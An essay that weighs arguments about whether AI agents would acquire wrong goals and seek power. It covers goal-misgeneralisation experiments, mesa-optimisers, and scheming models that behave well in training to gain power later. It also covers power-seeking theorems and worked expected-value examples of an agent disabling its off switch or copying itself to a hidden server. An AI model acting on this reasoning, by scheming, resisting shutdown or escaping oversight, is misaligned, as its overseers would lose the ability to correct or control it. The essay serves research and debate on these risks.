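One of the games takes place in a maze that contains keys and locked chests. The agent picks up any key it touches, and reaching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent gets a reward for every chest it opens and nothing for keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In a maze with five keys and ten chests, the agent can open at most five chests, and with so many around it will soon come across one. An agent that collected every key it found, and opened chests when it happened to pass them, would therefore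 earn nearly as much as an agent whose only goal was to open chests.

The researchers then put the trained agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right-hand corner of the screen. It could still navigate mazes as well as before, and the reward had been correct from the start. The researchers suggest that keys were an easier goal to learn than opened chests because they come along more often.

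*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the same game and sorts the mazes by whether the two goals lead to different behaviour. In mazes with three keys and ten chests, they mostly do not. An agent that values keys for their own sake picks them up a little too early but still opens chests. In mazes with ten keys and three chests, the same agent makes long detours. If developers train only on mazes with few keys, the rewards barely distinguish between the two goals.

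Langosco and colleagues give a precise meaning to the claim that an agent in a maze has a "goal" by comparing two explanations of its path. The first is that the agent is heading for a goal, and they average the path's probability over all the goals it might have. The second is that the agent is a "device" following a fixed rule without any goal. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward in the new setting but the first explanation still fits its path better. The researchers tried this on a simple grid. For an agent that headed reliably for its target's old location, the calculation gave a 99.99 per cent probability that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was about 7 per cent for another agent, which had only memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation soon becomes impractical for large systems, so nobody can use it to identify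 a language model's goals.

In another game, the agent had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The part of the system that estimates how much reward is still to come gave its highest estimates beside the end wall, where the coin had always been, and the presence of a coin made no real difference to them. Yet when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. It had learned to go right, even though its designers had rewarded it for reaching the coin and its own reward estimates were highest at the wall.

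Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. Varying the target's position helped less in a maze game with a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese around within a region in the top right-hand corner during training, and the agent kept relying on the corner to find its way until that region was quite large.

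These results count against the idea that training produces an arbitrary goal, since a little variety was sometimes enough to produce the right one. But designers can only vary what they have thought of and can safely stage. They cannot stage a real opportunity for an AI to overpower the people in charge, which would be a much larger change from training than a coin in an unusual place. This is why Yudkowsky doubts that good behaviour would continue in dangerous conditions.

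### Learned optimisers

The key-collecting agent may have followed a habit, such as turning towards whatever looked like a key, without planning anything. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate learned optimisation. A *learned optimiser*, or mesa-optimiser, is a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal it was trained on. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimiser.

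A system is an optimiser in their sense if it searches through options and compares them by some internal standard, as a route planner compares routes. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most networks that recognise photographs are like the bottle cap in this respect, but a network that compared plans by an internal standard would be an optimiser. The training algorithm is one too, since it searches for weights that score well. The programmers choose the standard that the algorithm uses, but the network's own standard would be whatever happened to produce good scores.

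Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. The agent would earn the same reward whether its goal was to reach a door or to reach something red. If someone later puts it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may go to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between what people want and what they reward the *outer* alignment problem. Solving it does not solve the *inner* alignment problem, which is the gap between that reward and the goal of a learned optimiser.

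An agent that plans can do more damage with a wrong goal than one that follows habits, because it can find ways to reach the goal that never came up in training. Training could produce such an agent without anyone intending it, since planning is useful in many tasks. However, Hubinger and colleagues admitted that very little was known about when training produces a planner.

That gap in knowledge matters less than it did in 2019, because developers now build agents on purpose. Auto-GPT, an early attempt, gave ChatGPT internet access and other tools so that it could pursue a task by itself, and the OpenAI systems that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also designed as agents. Carlsmith also expects developers to have good reasons to train systems that optimise over long periods. People who fear a lethal agent therefore no longer need to argue that agency will appear by accident, but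 they still need to argue that the agent's goal will be wrong.

### Scheming

Testing an agent in a maze full of keys would quickly show that it hoards them. *Scheming* would be much harder to detect. A scheming agent behaves well in training or tests in order to gain the power to pursue a different goal later, which could produce the treacherous turn that Bostrom described.

Carlsmith imagines a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins, but that training leaves with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible over all time. If the model understands its situation, it can work out that pursuing paperclips openly would cause the training algorithm to change the model's weights, and probably its goal. It therefore collects gold coins and waits. It gets the same reward as a model whose goal really is to collect gold coins, so the reward alone would not cause the algorithm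 to change it.

For this to happen, the model must know that it is in training and understand how training works, which Carlsmith calls situational awareness. It must also care about what happens after the current task ends, and behaving well now must be an effective way to get power later. A goal that extends beyond the task might form early, before the model understands training, and then survive because the model starts to protect it. Or training might turn an ordinary model into a schemer, if that were the easiest way to raise its scores. Carlsmith questions whether this second route is possible, because gradient descent makes small changes and each one would have to improve the reward.

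He puts the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a model that is somewhat better than humans, coherently pursues goals, understands its situation, and has been trained with today's basic methods on varied, lengthy, real-world tasks. He is not estimating how likely such a model is to be built, or how likely its scheme is to work.

Carlsmith gives several reasons for thinking that scheming is less likely than not. Scheming may fail to protect the model's goal, because training continues to adjust the model, and a schemer behaves the same way whatever its hidden goal. The goal could drift from making paperclips to making staples without affecting the score. Scheming also requires extra reasoning about what the long-term goal requires and whether to act yet, which may lower the model's performance. Developers could increase this disadvantage by putting models under time pressure, or by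 setting traps that look like opportunities to escape. And before a model understands its situation, training penalises any long-term goal that leads it to give up reward.

All this shows how a wrong goal could arise. Three arguments are supposed to show that it probably will.

### What does evolution show?

Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, but as their abilities grew, they invented contraception. Yudkowsky argues that this is the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence, and that it went wrong. He says people stayed roughly in line with what evolution selected for, even after they took up farming, until technology advanced too fast for natural selection to respond. He expects AI training to follow the same pattern, with abilities carrying over to new situations better than goals do. Someone who is wrong about where the lions are will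 soon find out, but nothing similar corrects a goal that differs from the intended one only in unfamiliar situations.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that evolution is a poor guide to gradient training because it never adjusts what a person has learned. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in AI capabilities that many people fear alignment would not keep up with.) Evolution slightly changes the genes once a generation, and each brain then learns for itself. If a brain makes two updates a second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion for every step of evolution, and much of what it learns is lost at death. AI developers directly adjust the network that will act. To repeat what evolution did, they would have to build an inner learner whose reward ignored human aims, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process,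 and leave it unsupervised, which Pope considers obviously dangerous.

He also denies that contraception is an example of a trained system failing in a new environment. A prehistoric hunter and a modern office worker each learned from scratch in different surroundings, so they resemble two separate training runs. If that is right, contraception looks more like reward misspecification, because the brain's reward system responds to sex and sweet food rather than to how many grandchildren a person has.

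*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that explaining a case doesn't make it worthless as evidence, since otherwise people would have to throw out nearly every comparison with the past. This is a fair point against Pope's most sweeping claim, that nobody should mention evolution at all when forecasting AI. But the evolution example still shows only that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. Hubinger and colleagues claimed little more when they called it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. The key-collecting agent shows the same thing happening under gradient training.

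We cannot tell from evolution how often training will go wrong, or how badly. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for using evolution to support the claim that AI trained by present methods will have preferences very different from human ones. The criticism is justified for that claim, because the claim needs evidence about AI training, and the differences Pope describes between evolution and AI training are large.

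### Are there simply more bad goals?

The second argument is a counting argument, which *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes in general form. If a process draws from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, it will probably produce an X. Applied to AI, the argument is that a huge number of goals would lead to good behaviour in training but very few of them are the intended one, so training will probably produce an unintended goal.

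Carlsmith applies this reasoning to scheming. To do well at collecting gold coins without scheming, a model has to want gold coins, something very closely tied to them, or the reward for collecting them. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these goals would give it a reason to perform well in training. He concludes that far more possible schemers than non-schemers would get high rewards.

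Carlsmith does not accept the argument in that strict form. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but people still build cars, because they do not arrange the parts at random. Suppose there were 2<sup>100</sup> scheming goals for every non-scheming one. If each step of training can halve the range of remaining goals, a hundred extra steps would be enough to overcome that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. He made up the ratio and heard the number of steps from a friend. He also compares the problem to guessing where Bob had dinner. Even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may have gone to a Mexican one because he likes Mexican food. Carlsmith is persuaded by a "hazy" version of the argument, in which the large number of ways to become a schemer is a reason to take the possibility seriously until someone explains why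 training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions, mainly because the same reasoning would also imply that nearly every network should overfit, meaning that it fits its training examples but gets everything else wrong. There are vastly more ways to overfit than to learn the underlying rule. For example, one network learned addition from 992 sums, out of 100 million possible pairs of numbers up to four digits long. It did so even though, of all the functions that give the right answer to those 992 sums, the share that gets at least half of the others right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to calculate.

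Belrose and Pope cite an experiment that deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on new ones. Such networks exist, often with weights close to those of good ones. Ordinary training instead found a solution that was right 98.5 per cent of the time on new examples, in a test where the bad ones scored under 53 per cent and guessing would score 50. Networks therefore do not generalise well merely because the bad solutions are out of reach. The counting argument relies on the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility an equal chance when nothing favours any of them, but gradient descent does favour some solutions.

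The parody defeats the strict argument, which Carlsmith had already declined to rely on, but it is less effective against scheming. A network that has memorised its sums fails on new ones, so good results on new sums rule out memorisation. A schemer would also answer new questions correctly, because it would expect people to check its answers. As one commenter on the essay puts it, every goal is compatible with the problems in training if the best way to achieve it is to cooperate for now. Others reply that a proper count must give more weight to simpler goals, and that such a count predicts that networks will learn to add. But this weighting requires a judgement about which goals are simple for a neural network, and the conclusion then depends much less on the number of goals.

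Belrose and Pope's deeper objection is that an AI system has no goal apart from its behaviour. They think there is no hidden fact about whether a frog snapping at a fly is aiming at flies or at little black dots. Evolution selected frogs that behaved well in the situations they were likely to meet, and developers need the same from AI. Even a system that searches for plans by an internal standard may not pursue that standard in any coherent way. They imagine hospital software that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that an internal classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. In their example, more searching would lead the software to plans that the classifier misjudges, such as telling staff to clean the operating theatre endlessly and never operate, rather than to blackmailing the managers.

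This is a good reason not to assume that a strong optimiser with an odd internal standard becomes a mastermind. But the main worry remains, because the situations that an AI system is "likely to meet" include some that its training did not cover. A system that behaves well until it has a chance to take power, and then takes it, would be just as dangerous if the cause was a pattern of behaviour rather than a hidden goal.

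The essay puts the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at 0.1 per cent or less. Its main argument doesn't support a number that low, because showing that one reason for a belief is bad does not show that the belief is false. The essay also gives brief reasons for thinking that networks are biased against scheming. One is that they tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs do, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. These reasons deserve testing, and experiments on language models give more direct evidence than any count of goals.

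### Does capability force a system to maximise one goal?

The third argument is that a sufficiently capable system would act as though it were maximising something. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement, can be led in a circle. Starting with tea, it pays for cocoa, then for coffee, then for tea, and ends up where it began with threepence less. Mathematical results called coherence theorems show, roughly, that an agent avoids this sort of loop only if it acts as though it were maximising *expected utility*. That means using a utility function to give every outcome a number, multiplying each number by the probability that an action leads to that outcome, and choosing the action with the highest total. Omohundro and Yudkowsky have both argued from such results that a sufficiently capable system would behave like a maximiser,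 because it would not let others exploit it. A maximiser with the wrong utility function would sacrifice anything that the function leaves out.

Bales and colleagues note that Bales and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have challenged this argument, partly because simple versions of it overstate the connection between avoiding exploitation and maximising expected utility. For example, an agent with no settled preference between two paintings could still avoid exploitation by never accepting anything worse than an offer it has already turned down.

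Shah and another alignment researcher, Richard Ngo, have raised a different problem, which is that being a maximiser in this sense rules out very little. Any behaviour maximises some utility function. Hubinger and colleagues construct one by giving a score of 1 if the system does exactly what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. Even a bottle cap maximises a function of this kind. The theorems therefore cannot show that a capable system will have goals about the distant future or aim to rearrange the world. They would be alarming only with a further premise, from another source, about what the utility function is likely to contain.

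Of the three arguments, this one gives the fear the least support, though commercial pressure may still push AI systems some way in the direction it describes. An agent that kept paying to undo its own decisions would annoy its customers, and developers would train the fault out. But correcting such faults can stop well short of creating a relentless maximiser. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* gives the example of horses, which have goals of a sort but don't zealously optimise for anything, and are probably worth much more to people than they would be if they did.

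### Knowing what people want

Optimists also have a positive case, which begins with the fact that language models already understand human values rather well. Older warnings often described a machine that takes a wish too literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments on them. Thorstad responds to such stories by citing the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models have a high degree of moral understanding and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, which was already far from the best model available. It refused to infect anyone and said that the point of curing cancer was to reduce suffering and save lives. He also asked it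 about collecting keys and ignoring the chests, and it explained why that would be a mistake.

But knowing what people want is different from wanting it. A successful con man understands his victim's hopes very well. A schemer would need the same kind of understanding to pass its tests, and Carlsmith observes that schemers and non-schemers alike would have to represent ideas such as honesty and human values in detail. GPT-4o's answers show that it has those ideas and uses them when asked a question, but not which considerations would guide a more capable successor after long training on tasks where cutting corners earned a higher reward.

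Still, a network needs a concept of human welfare before training can make it care about human welfare. If it already has that concept, training only needs to connect it to what the system does, which ought to be easier. Agents built on language models also take their instructions in ordinary words, so their understanding of those words affects what they do. This seriously weakens the fear that a machine will misunderstand its instructions, but not the fear that it will understand them and do something else because of how it was trained.

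Belrose and Pope are more optimistic because they think training makes a system imitate its data. If the data show people pursuing ordinary aims in ordinary ways, they expect the system to mostly do the same. They concede that training data contain contradictory patterns, and that nobody knows which will dominate in unfamiliar situations or in an agent over the long run, the cases that worry alignment researchers most.

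In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a system's habits but need not become its goal. When an agent gets a reward, the algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and this works even if the agent has no concept of reward. The coin agent, for example, learned to run right and did not pursue the reward itself. Turner's argument weakens the assumption that a powerful AI would naturally want to seize control of its own reward signal. But it also means that people cannot rely on getting the goal they reward. His argument doesn't settle whether the habits would be kindness and honesty or the equivalent of hoarding keys.

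The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that people could avoid the problem by not building such agents. Bales and colleagues summarise him as claiming that advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind is possible and desirable. Drexler imagined a large collection of services instead of one general agent. One might translate documents and another might design circuits. Each would finish a limited task and stop, without planning what came next. People, or other limited services, would combine the results. If a translation service learned a slightly wrong goal, it would produce bad translations, and its users could replace it.

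Much AI already works this way, and a society that relied on services for its most dangerous work would be safer. But many tasks take weeks and require constant decisions, and customers will pay for a system that handles them without supervision. Auto-GPT showed how easily a language model that answers questions can be turned into an agent that pursues a task on its own. Drexler's alternative would therefore protect people only if practically everyone with access to the most capable models stuck to it, and the leading companies have already chosen to build agents.

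## Why would such an agent seek power over people?

An agent with the wrong goal would not necessarily want power over people. The agent that hoarded keys in a maze, for example, threatened nobody. People who expect a more capable agent to be dangerous rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will want the same means, such as survival and resources. They are probably right that an agent with a long-running goal would usually have some reason to avoid shutdown. It is much less clear that this reason would be strong enough to make the agent take power from humanity, because that depends on what else it values and how likely the attempt is to succeed.

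### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom calls a means convergent if getting it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a wide range of goals and situations. He infers that such means are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad points out that this runs together a claim about what would help an agent and a claim about what it will do, and that the fear of a catastrophe needs a stronger claim than either. Applied to power, the three claims are:

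1. Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
2. Many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power.
3. They will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, they will permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last of these supports the fear. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He does pursue money in a modest way, in that he wants his employer to pay him every month. Hardly anyone seeks control of the whole world, and most people would not want it even if they thought they could get it. An AI agent that asked for a faster computer and accepted a refusal would also be pursuing power, but in a way that gave no cause for worry.

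In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow similarly argues that something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. A billion pounds would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't going to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail. He therefore distrusts the common claim that an AI system "will be incentivised" to get resources. That can mean that the resources would be useful, which is easy to show, or that trying to get them would be rational, which can't be shown without knowing the costs, the risks and the alternatives.

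Whether such an agent would seek power over people also depends on what "power" means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that survival, resources, knowledge and greater intelligence are all forms of power, and he quotes Carlsmith's remark that power is useful "almost by definition". Gallow agrees that this is true on some definitions, such as the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up. But a supply of birthday candles would also be worth having if you gave nothing up to get it, and nobody concludes from this that superintelligent robots will seek birthday candles. Gaining power in this sense also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. For example, a system that proves theorems gains power from a better method of checking proofs.

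### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The early case for convergence consisted mostly of examples. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that was told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, and turned the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. Critics such as LeCun replied that people who worry about such machines are projecting human instincts onto them. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with a mathematical proof that doesn't assume the machine has any instincts.

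They used a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent making choices. The world has a finite number of *states*. In each state the agent chooses an *action*, which moves it to another state, sometimes partly at random. A *reward function* gives every state a number, which the agent receives whenever it is there. A *discount rate* between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. At 0 only the next step matters, and close to 1 the distant future matters almost as much as the present. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that maximises discounted reward.

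Suppose a warehouse robot can switch itself off, settle in the loading bay or settle in the storeroom. It then stays in the state it chose for good and collects that state's reward at every step. A patient robot will choose the state with the highest reward. We don't know the rewards, so we draw all three independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes ties practically impossible. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that shutdown is best is 1/3. If there are *n* final states besides shutdown, the probability is 1/(*n* + 1), which is 1/10 when there are nine.

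Although the robot in this example has no fear of shutdown, it tends to stay on because shutdown is a single outcome and staying on leads to several, at least one of which will probably have a higher reward.

To connect this with power, Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They take one reward function, work out the most reward the agent could collect from a given state, and average the result over all the reward functions it might have. They subtract the reward for the state the agent is already in, since it has no control over that, and rescale the total so that it does not grow without limit for very patient agents:

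power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here γ is the discount rate, *R*(*s*) is the reward for state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a robot that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A robot that can still choose between the loading bay and the storeroom has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With nine final states available, it has a power of 9/10.

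The theorem applies to any reward function, without assuming that rewards are drawn at random. It concerns all the ways of shuffling the function's numbers among the states. If the numbers are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them to off, loading bay and storeroom. The off state gets the 3 in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four. In this sense, staying on is best under "most" shuffles.

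The proof works by swapping shutdown's reward with the storeroom's, which turns any assignment of rewards that makes shutdown best into one that makes the storeroom best. Every assignment that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours staying on, so shutdown can never be best under a majority of assignments. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version. Suppose that the possibilities one action opens up include a relabelled copy of everything another action opens up, and that the agent cannot reach those states in some other way. Then for any reward function, the action with more possibilities is optimal for at least as many relabellings as the other one.

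Few realistic worlds have such a neat structure, but the requirements are looser for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. In the paper's example from the video game *Pac-Man*, a ghost will kill the player if he goes left, and the game will then stay on its final screen for ever. The other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to go left, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring system.

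In their discussion, Turner and colleagues say they expect that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could, and conjecture that far-sighted ones would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents. They proved neither claim about the real world. Their theorem concerns optimal behaviour in a finite world that the agent can observe completely, and even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. They also say they do not yet understand when, or whether, seeking power in their sense tends to disempower others.

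Even inside the model, the action that brings more power isn't always the better one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small example with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. Going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east to one with power 2/3, yet going north is optimal with probability only 1/3. This can happen because power is an average over reward functions, and an action can raise that average by being much better for a minority of them while being slightly worse for the rest.

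### What the theorem leaves out

Thorstad does not dispute the mathematics. He denies that it supports the claim that AI agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe, and gives three reasons.

One objection is that the theorem concerns the wrong step of the argument. Resistance to shutdown matters mainly as a reply to people who say they would just switch off an AI system that tried to take over. It helps to show that a system with dangerous aims could carry them out, but not that it would have such aims. As Turner and colleagues define power, an agent that wanted to save whales or benefit humanity would also have more of it if it were better able to do so.

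This is right about what the theorem proves, but it makes the conclusion sound more harmless than it is. If an agent does something its owners dislike and they cannot switch it off, they have already lost control of it. But they might lose nothing more. For example, a chess program that copied itself to a forgotten server and played there undisturbed would have avoided shutdown without disempowering anyone. To conclude that an agent would cause a catastrophe, we also need a reason to think that it could be safe from people only by ruling them.

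Thorstad next objects that if agents avoid shutdown because there are more possibilities elsewhere, engineers can easily change the count. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of linked states that an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. Suppose the robot has nine final states in the warehouse and Dreamland has 20 states, all linked to one another. If every state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, the probability that the best of the 29 is in Dreamland is 20/29, or about 69 per cent. With one shutdown state instead of the 20, the robot would choose shutdown only one time in ten.

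Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then the danger has an easy solution. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting sheep in one corner of Dreamland and counting them in another, and so would give all 20 states similar rewards. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but it gives up the method of counting. If the 20 dream states all have exactly the same reward, the chance that Dreamland is best falls back to 1/10. By the same reasoning, if the robot sees no difference between the nine places in the warehouse, the chance that shutdown is best rises from 1/10 to 1/2. The result depends on which differences the agent cares about, which the theorem does not specify.

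The last objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on relabelled versions of them. Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the road, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her. If he could also blackmail her, at −150, or murder her, at −500, only a quarter of the relabellings would favour helping, down from half. But the extra options would not make him more dangerous, because his upbringing did not make him equally likely to value each of the four most highly. He thinks the same could be true of an AI system with a reasonable, though imperfect, ability to learn values from reasonable training.

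This is the most serious of the three objections, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it. They say that only someone who knows nothing else about an arbitrary reward function should expect it to favour seeking power, and that in practice people know designers try to specify a good one. Critics of counting arguments about training make a similar point when they reply that gradient descent does not pick goals at random. The objection does not settle which goals training produces, so an agent might still learn one that makes power attractive, but anyone who expects this has to argue from how training works.

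Researchers have since tried to make that connection. According to *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent which has learned a goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is closer to how developers build AI systems, but it still averages over a set of goals. Clark also cites Turner's later view that reward need not become a system's goal, which is a reason to be cautious about applying a theorem on optimal behaviour to trained systems.

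### What would an agent with random desires do?

To test the inference, Gallow imagines a perfectly rational superintelligence called Sia and asks what she would choose. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that her desires are a random selection from all possible desires.

If Sia has only two options in a one-off decision, random desires are equally likely to favour either. With more than two, she is more likely to choose some options than others, and Gallow finds three biases. One is that Sia tends to choose options that leave less to chance. An option with a guaranteed outcome is worth as much to her as that outcome, which could be extremely good or extremely bad. An option that might lead to any of a hundred outcomes is worth an average of them all, which is usually middling and so rarely the best available.

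Sia also tends to keep her present desires. In Gallow's example, she can keep them and choose between *a* and *b*, or first adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. The possible outcomes are *a* with her present desires, *b* with her present desires, and *a* with new desires. If how much she now likes each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be her favourite, so she will keep her desires two times out of three.

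*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the view that rational agents will tend to protect their goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal is not failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This may be right about what rationality requires of an agent over time. But an agent that chooses by comparing expected outcomes decides before the change, when it still has the old goal and can foresee that a successor with a different goal will neglect the old one. Such an agent would still tend to prevent the change.

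The remaining bias is towards options that allow more choices later, and it most closely resembles the result of Turner and colleagues. Suppose that each day Sia can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. She will take the first prize only if she prefers it to every later one, so she will probably wait.

A bias towards options that may lead to many choices doesn't imply that Sia will try to stay alive. Gallow gives a counterexample in which she can either take a safe option, which guarantees her survival and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again, and so on. Playing roulette opens up more choices, so the bias makes her favour it despite the risk of death.

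The link to disempowering people is weaker still. People might threaten Sia's existence and so reduce the number of choices ahead of her, but other agents also force decisions on her, and a world without them might involve fewer choices. Sia's preference for predictable options counts against attacking humanity, because the outcome would depend heavily on how people responded. Even if her biases made an attack more likely, it could still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe.

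Gallow's argument is very effective against anyone who thinks that total ignorance of an AI system's goals is enough to predict a takeover, but less so against someone who expects training to produce a particular type of goal. The random desires he assumes are stranger than almost any goal that training would produce. He assumes we can infer nothing from how much Sia likes one possible world about how much she likes any other. She might love a world with a thousand paperclips and loathe one with a thousand and one. More steel would be of little use to her, since she would be as likely to hate the result as to enjoy it. A goal that an agent learned by running a factory or managing investments would probably be more orderly, and more resources would usually help with it. Gallow does not deny this. He says that the dangers of AI are not easy to identify from an armchair, and wants empirical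 work on what AI systems are likely to desire.

### When the agent has a particular goal

Defenders of convergence can therefore argue from a specific goal instead of averaging over possible ones, which was only a substitute for knowing the goal. Suppose a company trains an agent to increase the company's profits for as long as possible, and the agent ends up with roughly that goal. We can see without a theorem about relabelled rewards that more money and computing power would help the agent, and that it would earn nothing if it were switched off. Because the goal is open-ended, the agent would always have a reason to seek more.

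Other goals give an agent much less reason to seek power. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. If it stopped to improve its own intelligence or gather resources, you would have to wait longer for the milk. Whether agents will want a lot of power therefore depends partly on how long and open-ended their tasks are, and companies can decide that.

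The milk agent would still have a reason to avoid shutdown on its way to the shop. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Clark turns this into an argument that doesn't require averaging over goals. If an agent must keep running for some time to achieve its goal, then by definition shutdown before that time is a loss, whatever the goal is. The expected loss is the probability that people will intervene multiplied by how much the intervention would set the goal back, so the agent benefits from anything that reduces either number.

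Clark admits that with all its conditions attached, this claim is nearly true by definition, and the conditions exclude some important cases. An agent that could start an irreversible process, or hand its task to someone else, would not need to keep running. More importantly, the claim applies only to an agent that sees no benefit in human intervention. If an agent is unsure what people want, an attempt to switch it off is evidence that it has misunderstood them. Even an agent that is sure of its goal may know that it makes mistakes and expect its overseers to catch some of them, so it could be better off with an off switch.

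Clark also describes a result by Thornley that agents meeting some fairly mild conditions will often try to prevent people from pressing a shutdown button, or to cause them to press it, even if they have to give up something they value to do so. The more patient the agents are, the more they will give up. Thornley has proposed avoiding this by building agents with deliberately incomplete preferences. Clark accepts that his own argument would not apply to them, because he assumes an agent that can rank all the outcomes it faces.

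Clark's reasoning about agents that do meet his conditions is easy to reproduce. He gave the bare premises to eight leading AI models from different developers and asked what followed. In 76 of 79 answers, the models concluded that possible human intervention lowers the goal's expected success. In 60, they clearly stated that the agent has a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. In a smaller, earlier trial, three of the eight models had not reached this second conclusion because the premises described human intervention as outside the agent's control, so Clark changed the wording. A single AI model scored all the answers without blinding, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. As Clark says, the test shows nothing about what any AI system wants.

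His most important concession is that the argument shows the agent has some reason to reduce human control, but not how strong that reason is. In his words, this gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

### When is resistance worthwhile?

A weak incentive can still determine what an agent does if the agent loses almost nothing by acting on it. Suppose an agent would get 100 points for finishing a project, but only 50 if people shut it down halfway through. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a shutdown, it expects to lose 5 points. It could try to disable its off switch, which would take time and effort worth 1 point, but if people caught it, they would certainly shut it down.

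If the attempt is as likely to fail as to succeed, the agent expects to lose 26 points by trying, because it spends 1 point on effort and has an even chance of losing another 50. It does better to leave the switch alone. If the attempt is 99 per cent likely to succeed, the expected loss from trying falls to 1.5 points, and the agent does better to resist. Its goal is the same in both cases. People who fear a treacherous turn therefore take little comfort from the good behaviour of weaker systems, which may comply with their overseers only because they would probably fail if they resisted.

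Gallow objects to the assumption that taking power would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. A drawback is something the agent does not want, so this assumption is already a claim about its desires. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might not want to take time off to subdue humanity. This is a fair warning against assuming that intelligence reduces every drawback. But greater ability does reduce some drawbacks for a great many goals, including the time a task takes and the risk of failure. If a takeover took a week and let the agent calculate for a million years longer, a preference for uninterrupted work would have to be very strong to prevent it.

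The agent's other values may be a much stronger deterrent. Suppose the agent in the example also cares about being honest with its overseers, and would lose 10 points by tricking them. It would then lose 11.5 points by resisting, even with a 99 per cent chance of success, so it leaves the switch alone. This is why Thorstad thinks ordinary misalignment is not enough for a catastrophe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, for example, would be misaligned, but there would be no reason to fear it.

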